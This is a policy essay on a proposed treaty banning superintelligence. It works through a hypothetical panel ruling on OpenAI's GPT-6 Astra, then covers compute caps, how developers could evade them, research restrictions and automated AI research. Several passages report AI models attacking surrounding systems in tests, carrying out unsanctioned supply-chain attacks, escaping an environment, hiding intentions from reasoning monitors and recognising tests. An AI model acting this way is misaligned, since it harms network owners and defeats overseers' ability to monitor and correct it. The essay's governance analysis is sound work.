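OpenAI would have had to refer Astra on 7 August. The three screening members would surely have put the probability above 1%, since a leading developer had just announced that it couldn't rule out its highest level of danger. Their order would have gone further than OpenAI's own precautions. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, held back a large run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, and released Astra six days later. The order would have kept the run paused and delayed the release until a ruling on 6 October.

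#### Can it disable a state?

The best evidence that it can is OpenAI's Critical rating and the previously unknown flaws Astra found in a well-defended browser and operating system. Irregular's results are mixed. Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

None of this involved a whole government or electricity grid, or staff spending weeks trying to recover their network. But the sample clause would let Astra use as many copies as the best-equipped party could run, and no published test has used nearly that many. Suppose the panel puts the probability at 10%.

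#### Can it escape oversight?

The two main sources seem to contradict each other. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems when a task was too hard, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% and 0% for what seems to be the same or a similar test, and the panel should ask about the discrepancy. But in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra misbehaved more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

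Both results may be right. AISI used other AI models to simulate the entire scenario, including the outside world, so Astra faced different opportunities to misbehave. AISI's headline figure also counts only completed attacks, and a less skilled model will complete fewer of them even if it tries as often. In any case, both results measure propensity, while the treaty's definition depends on capability.

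There is less evidence on capability. Astra can hide its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety Overview* suggests that this may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. No published test seems to have measured whether Astra can keep a copy of itself running while a competent team searches for it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their environment, but OpenAI says Astra was not among them. Suppose the panel puts the chance that Astra can escape at 15%, and the chance that it can disable a state, if it can escape, at 30%. The chance that it can do both is then 4.5%.

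#### Can it upend international stability?

Under the recommended wording, the panel wouldn't have to answer this separately. It would ask only whether Astra could destroy a state's nuclear deterrent, and nothing published suggests that it could. Under the original test, members would have to guess how governments would react. Suppose they think stability would be at risk only if Astra had both other abilities, and that even then the chance would be one half. The overall probability that stability would be at risk is then about 2%.

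#### The ruling, and a review in December

On 6 October, the panel would keep the restrictions in place without determining that Astra is superintelligent. Two months later, it would have grounds for a review. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy, a simulation of a company's computer networks, in every completed run. The simulated company does sensitive commercial research and has separate networks for its offices, management and research. AISI did not plant a route through them. To succeed, the models had to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator.

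Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. Eleven successes in 11 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 76%.

OpenAI could make a good case at the hearing that the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. A router error had let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had switched off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network also had no staff to notice an intruder. A government could reply by citing Haigh, who said the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British companies' networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies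 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds his remark that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Taking over one company's network still counts only as a breach, or deep access. Suppose a model that can disable the reference state has a 95% chance of beating Zero Energy this reliably, and a model that can't has a 40% chance. The result raises the probability that Astra can disable a state from 10% to about 21%. Because the two abilities tend to go together, the probability that it can escape also rises, from 15% to about 19%, and the probability that it can do both doubles to about 9%.

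| Wording of the definition | Probability in October | Probability in December | Meets a 1% standard? | Meets a 10% standard? | Meets a 50% standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts ("and") | 2% | 5% | Yes | No | No |
| Escape, plus disabling a state or destroying its deterrent | 4.5% | 9% | Yes | No | No |
| Any one part ("or") | 20% | 30% | Yes | Yes | No |

The new evidence doesn't change any of the answers in the table. Under every wording, Astra stays restricted with a 1% standard, and the panel makes no determination against it with a 50% standard. The choice between "and" and "or" affects the outcome only for standards between 1% and 50%.

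Two drafting choices could change the outcome. Under the recommended wording, Astra would fail if the 10% standard applied to each part separately, because the parts have probabilities of 21% and 19%, even though the chance of both is only 9%. If the panel treated the three original parts as independent, it would multiply their probabilities and get about 0.2% in December, low enough to clear Astra even at the 1% standard.

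Loose wording would have a larger effect. If any breach counted as compromising national security, Astra would almost certainly meet that part of the definition. With "or" between the parts, the treaty would then ban Astra even at the 50% standard. With "and", if evading one monitor also counted as escaping oversight, only the panel's guess about international stability would keep Astra legal.

Under the 99-to-1 ratio, a 9% chance is enough to keep a popular product off the market, which will seem excessive to many governments. A government that rejects this result should argue for a lower ratio. At nine to one, the threshold would be 10%, and Astra, just below it at 9%, could go on sale.

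#### What evidence is missing

Most of all, the panel would need runs against the full reference state, starting from outside the networks and with staff defending them. AISI already plans a version of Zero Energy with one starting point outside the network and one inside. The panel would also need a contest between a version of Astra that doesn't refuse and a team that hunts for its copies.

Records of real incidents could also change the estimates. Help Net Security reports that the OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal opened non-public files, but doesn't say which model the agent used. Engadget mentions that some of the online services run by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. If investigators traced that hack to Astra working mostly on its own, the panel would have its first evidence of disruption to a real state.

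OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. If it is a further-trained version of GPT-6 Astra, as the name suggests, the interim order would have blocked it. If OpenAI trained it separately, the panel would have needed to open a second case before finishing the first.

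## Limits that apply before the panel can rule

The Astra example assumes that people can still lock a system away once the panel has ruled against it. They might fail to contain a system that met the definition, because the definition covers only systems that can defeat attempts to shut them down. Such a system might not try to escape, but the parties would be relying on luck. A developer could also break the treaty by accident, since nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. A faster panel wouldn't solve either problem. The treaty therefore needs limits that apply earlier, to the ingredients of a superintelligence or to weaker systems that could help build one.

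### A lawyer's case against banning an outcome

A lawyer made the legal version of this objection in a 2025 forum post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. Campaigners often propose to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objects that such a rule can't take effect until the harm is done, when nobody is left to enforce it. Other laws apply before harm occurs. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has deliberately breached it, and US export-control law punishes supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. The lawyer wants strict liability (liability without proof of intent or carelessness) for building systems with precursor capabilities, which might include copying themselves, acquiring resources on a large scale and deceiving people systematically.

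The lawyer also expects a vague ban to work like the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, which let companies build the prohibited systems internally and mostly punish violations with fines. Companies would treat the fines as a business cost and go right up to the legal limit, as multinationals do with tax. The lawyer guesses that multinationals get away with about 80% of what they attempt, and a ban on superintelligence that worked no better would fail.

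This argument defeats a ban on "extinction-causing AI", but it only partly applies to the three-part test, because the word "can" lets the panel rule against a system that hasn't yet harmed anyone. The lawyer's precursors share the test's remaining weakness, since testers can't discover that a model copies itself until somebody has trained it. Precursor bans give an earlier warning, but a developer still can't be sure before a training run that it will be legal. Only limits on inputs, such as chips, computation and research methods, provide that certainty.

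The lawyer's model is nuclear arms control, with its precise figures of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km. The post overstates the role of these figures. The first two are amounts whose diversion IAEA inspectors aim to detect, and the missile figures come from an informal export-control arrangement. More fundamentally, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, while the computation needed for a given AI capability falls every year.

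One commenter pointed out that most proposed bans already rely on limits on computation or chips, and the lawyer conceded that the original claim was too broad. The lawyer also thought the former US ban on assault weapons had been workable as law because it listed models, features and magazine sizes. A critic replied that many of the listed features were cosmetic and that more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A precise list of AI precursors could fail in the same way if it described what dangerous systems look like rather than what makes them dangerous.

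Another commenter would reverse the burden of proof and ban everything except a "Verifiably Incapable System", such as a model trained only on protein structures. A critic replied that the same approach would classify a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon. But regulators can exempt whole categories of obviously harmless things. As someone else noted, nothing that existed in 1925 is a nuclear weapon, and neither is anything that weighs less than a kilogram. For AI, the nearest equivalent to weight is the computation used in training.

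### Caps on training compute

A developer can estimate training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), before starting a run. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would have banned the development, possession and use of systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulated those above 10²¹. Taken literally, the ban would have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March and was already selling. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the cap.

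MIRI's second draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the same cap but lets people keep using existing models. It sets four limits:

- Inspectors must approve and monitor any training run above 10²² FLOP.
- Nobody may give a model that predates the agreement more than 10²³ FLOP of further training in one run.
- Nobody may carry out any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
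- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, in a monitored facility.

The second limit exists because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the fourth limit by accident. ControlAI had earlier proposed licensing data centres above 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is roughly 100 H100s if both proposals count operations in the same way.

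MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table extends that estimate to larger clusters, assuming they run equally efficiently.

| H100 chips | How easily governments could find them, in MIRI's view | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Probably with difficulty | 2 years | 40 years |
| 100 | Perhaps with difficulty | 4 months | 6 years |
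| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 | Probably quite easily | 28 hours | 23 days |
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 2 days |

The third row is the most worrying because a secret cluster of 1,000 chips, which governments might never find, could finish a banned run in less than two weeks. The cap would restrain companies that obey the law, but it would work against a secret project only if the parties also knew where the chips were.

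A cap on computation also covers harmless systems, such as a very large model for reading medical scans. MIRI's draft lets officials exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses they consider safe. But it also presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The panel then doesn't have to prove that intent, but a careless hospital would be treated like a rogue laboratory. The treaty should instead make exceeding the cap a separate breach with its own penalties, and let the panel decide whether a system is superintelligent.

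The cap also doesn't cover improvements that involve no training, such as giving an old model better tools, running more copies of it or letting it reason for longer. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly and proposes limiting computation only because developers can measure it in advance.

### How better algorithms wear a cap down

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. MIRI's draft uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 10²⁴ cap, a twentieth of GPT-4's computation, would stop preventing new models of GPT-4's ability about 2.7 years after GPT-4's training (3^2.7 ≈ 20).

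To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties would have to lower the cap threefold every year.

| Years after the treaty starts | Cap needed to block the same capability | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1 day |

After six years, an unmonitored cluster could do in a day what had once taken it two years. The parties would have to shrink the permitted clusters too, and eventually inspect ordinary computers, which MIRI considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

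*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which Leahy and Alfour wrote from ControlAI's side of the debate, gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model from 2019. OpenAI may have spent about $43,000 training it, while training an equivalent now costs about $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year over seven years. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware rather than better algorithms, but a rule based on cost would still have become outdated almost as fast.

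Progress also comes in jumps. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress would. A more troubling example, from a commenter on the lawyer's post, is that about four months after OpenAI announced its first "reasoning" model, university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000. No cap on computation would prevent superintelligence if it depended on a technique that inexpensive.

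### Getting around the cap

The simplest way to evade the cap is to split training into several runs, because MIRI's limits apply to each run separately. A company could train one model in a hundred stages of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, each too small to need approval. The stages would total 9 × 10²³ FLOP, almost the full cap, without an inspector ever seeing the model. The treaty should count all the computation used to train a model and the models it came from. Inspectors could look for a series of runs that each stop just below the approval threshold, or for runs that start from a model saved at the end of another run.

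A company could also divide the chips, for example by putting 3,000 H100s in 200 buildings, 15 in each. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, and it restricts research into training across scattered sites. The parties would still have to detect the arrangement. Chip sales would be the best evidence, since the company would have paid more than $90 million for hardware that supposedly belonged to 200 small offices. Electricity use and whistleblowers could help confirm it.

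Companies can also move abroad. Leahy and Alfour oppose a purely American ban on new data centres partly because developers would build them in other countries, or put the money into better algorithms for the data centres they already have. The Cabinet Office made a similar argument when members of the House of Lords again proposed the "kill switch". According to Mondaq (2026), it objected that blocking access in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. This is a good reason to want a treaty, but the same problem would arise under a treaty that some states don't join.

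A state outside the treaty would still need chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. MIRI proposes that the parties track every new AI chip from the factory and normally refuse to sell any to non-members. That would slow a state that starts from nothing, but not one that has stockpiled chips or can make its own. China has an emerging supply chain, so export controls would weaken each year if it stayed out. Early signs would include large purchases of memory chips, unexplained power stations and AI researchers who stop publishing.

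### Restricting research

Because better algorithms make the cap less effective, MIRI also proposes to restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. An international technical body would classify this research as either controlled, which it would monitor, or prohibited. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done prohibited research. Inspectors would also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

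This is the most intrusive limit, and the easiest to apply too widely. A method that makes language models cheaper to train may do the same for models that design drugs, and a researcher may not know which models it helps until the work is finished. The limit also can't control ideas that people keep in their heads. A small team could work out a better method on paper, test it on a few chips and use it only after its state had left the treaty.

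Classifying AI research may be unconstitutional in the United States. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that it would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow. They think the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms but not weights, but they also count restrictions on releasing open models, or on access to models over the internet, as a prior restraint. A cap on training runs might be easier to defend, since it doesn't directly stop anyone from publishing. Since 1946, the US government has treated some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

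### Precursors and dangerous capabilities in the two bills

According to Mondaq, the UK bill would have the government monitor precursors and restrict them where they could materially contribute to superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour count as precursors all the tools, techniques and equipment critical to developing superintelligence, and even AI systems already in use. They acknowledge that many of these also have military, scientific and commercial value.

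A flexible category lets a government act against a new technique without waiting for Parliament. But almost anything could contribute to superintelligence, including electricity and mathematics degrees, so the category's scope depends on how officials interpret "materially". They could restrict most of the computer industry under a broad interpretation, while a narrow one could let a company divide a project among suppliers whose individual contributions all look minor. Investigators might detect this from the contracts, because the suppliers would all be delivering to the same customer.

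The US bill focuses on what systems can do. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, a new agency would monitor advanced AI at every stage for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, and supervise their removal. MeriTalk reports instead that the bill would prohibit systems with such capabilities. A developer could repair a model under the first version but might already have committed an offence under the second. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist.

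These capabilities are good early warnings because a system may acquire them well before it can disable a state. However, whether an attack is "unauthorised" depends on the network owner's consent. A model that can attack a network with consent can usually attack it without, so the rule could ban every security-testing tool. Removal is also hard to verify, since a model might still have the ability without showing it. The agency should therefore retrain and retest a copy after each removal, as the panel would with a model that passes its tests.

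The bill does address the lawyer's complaint about fines. It includes prison terms for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which generally means that the state dissolves them. A company cannot treat dissolution as a business expense, but a prosecutor may hesitate to dissolve one that employs thousands of people.

Another American proposal mixes early and late triggers. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Homeland Security secretary could order the shutdown of an AI that tried to conceal its capabilities or evade shutdown, or whose conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage. Acting on concealment or evasion could prevent a disaster. Acting after deaths or damage could only stop one from getting worse, and a system able to hide its abilities may cause no visible harm until it is ready to act.

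### Red lines with penalties attached

Under one plan, a coalition of middle powers would agree in advance on a series of red lines in AI research and the penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would rise from stricter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's population and 20% of its economic output, so no state would have to start alone.

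If members impose the penalties together, a developer's government knows the consequences of each step and can't easily retaliate against one member without confronting the rest. But the United States or China could offer individual members a better deal for staying out of a dispute. If members delayed after the first clear violation, each waiting for another to act, they would show that their threats were no longer credible.

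The plan would also ask middle powers to enforce a kind of rule they seldom have at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that their prohibitions mostly cover how people use AI, while the international debate on red lines is largely about what AI can do. Only about half of the use-based prohibitions are in binding law, and only about half specify a way to detect violations. States that can't detect violations by their own companies will have trouble accusing China of violating the treaty.

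A red line can also be crossed by accident, and a reported crossing can be a false alarm. An embargo does lasting damage even if the evidence later proves wrong. The parties could therefore suspend chip sales at once, since they can resume them later, and wait for the panel to confirm the crossing before imposing heavier penalties. Sanctions would have the least effect on a state that believed it was months from superintelligence, because it would expect to recover its losses. The lower red lines have to come early enough that no state yet believes this.

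### Automated AI research as a warning sign

AI that can do AI research is probably the most important precursor, because it could weaken all the other limits. If automation doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the computation needed for a given capability would fall ninefold each year instead of threefold (3² = 9). A capability that now needs 100 times the computation a cap allows would then come within the cap in about two years instead of four. MIRI's cap on training also doesn't restrict automated research itself, which consists of running existing models.

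When MIRI wrote its draft in 2025, it judged that existing systems didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves. It cited independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research would be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033. Developers have since reported rapid change. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

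These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and people supervised that work. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A company could also have AI write nearly all its code and still make discoveries no faster than before, if deciding what to try is the slow part.

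Outside tests also support this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to be conclusive, and companies may have better models than outsiders can test. Still, the evidence suggests that AI now does much of the labour of AI research but less of the judgement.

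A treaty should therefore base its threshold on AI's effect on research progress, not on AI's share of code or projects. Developers would control how that share was counted and could lower it by having staff approve more steps, a loophole the UK draft bill already contains. To measure the effect on progress, inspectors could give a model a known training method and ask it to produce an equally capable small model with less computation, then set human researchers the same task. If the AI achieved in a month what the field usually achieves in a year, the panel would have grounds to stop its use in AI research.

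This test is risky because a model that succeeds at it would discover the kind of method the treaty is meant to suppress. Inspectors would have to run it at a secure site and destroy the results. The test could also raise a false alarm, since methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones. And it would count against systems that people want for safety research, because the skills that make a model better at that research also make it better at discovering these methods.

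A developer could avoid the rule by describing its research agents as ordinary programming assistants, or by running them through a subsidiary in a state outside the treaty. MIRI accepts that inspectors will find it much harder to tell what an existing model is working on than to detect the training of a new one. Inspectors should check whether a company uses many of its chips to run models for no paying customer, and whether its models improve quickly although its staff and training runs haven't grown. Either sign could have an innocent explanation, but a company that shows both should have to show inspectors its research logs.

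### Setting and revising the limits

In MIRI's second draft, the head of the technical body can act alone to make urgent changes to the cap, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless both the American and Chinese governments approve them. Giving each government a veto works badly here because the cap weakens when no one revises it. A government that wanted a looser limit could block every revision and wait.

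The treaty should instead automatically cut the cap to a third of its level each year, unless the panel votes for a different figure. Nine of the 15 members could vote to lower it further, while raising it might take 12. The three members who screen referrals could make an emergency cut lasting 30 days. Three quarters of the parties could overrule the panel, as they could with determinations.

The panel could set the cap by taking the smallest training run known to have produced a precursor capability and dividing its compute to leave room for surprises. It would divide by three to cover the year until the next review and by 7.2 to cover another discovery as large as the transformer, or by about 22 in total. If the smallest such run used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cap would be about 9 × 10²³, close to MIRI's. Developers would have to declare their training compute to the panel, since many now keep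 it secret.

The monitored runs between 10²² FLOP and the cap would show whether the yearly cut was right. MIRI's draft already lets the technical body test new models to update its thresholds. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP performs like one that needed 3 × 10²³ a year earlier, the threefold estimate holds. If it performs like one that needed 10²⁴, progress has been tenfold, and the panel should cut the cap and find out whether anyone has broken the research rules.

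The yearly cuts can't continue indefinitely. A well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about 16 H100s, and after roughly four years the cap would forbid runs that it could finish in little more than a week. The parties would then have to choose between policing universities and accepting a higher risk. Effective research restrictions would postpone that choice, which is the best argument for them, even though they would hinder science.

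Companies will still look for loopholes in the limits between revisions. A commenter who works in Tokyo suggests copying Japan's tax authority, which publishes answers to companies' questions but doesn't treat those answers as binding when somebody exploits a loophole in bad faith. The panel could similarly halt a project that followed the wording of the limits while plainly defeating their purpose. But it shouldn't be able to send anyone to prison on that basis, because a developer can't be expected to guess how the panel will interpret that purpose. Criminal penalties should apply only to anyone who breaks the published numerical limits or continues after the panel has told them to stop.
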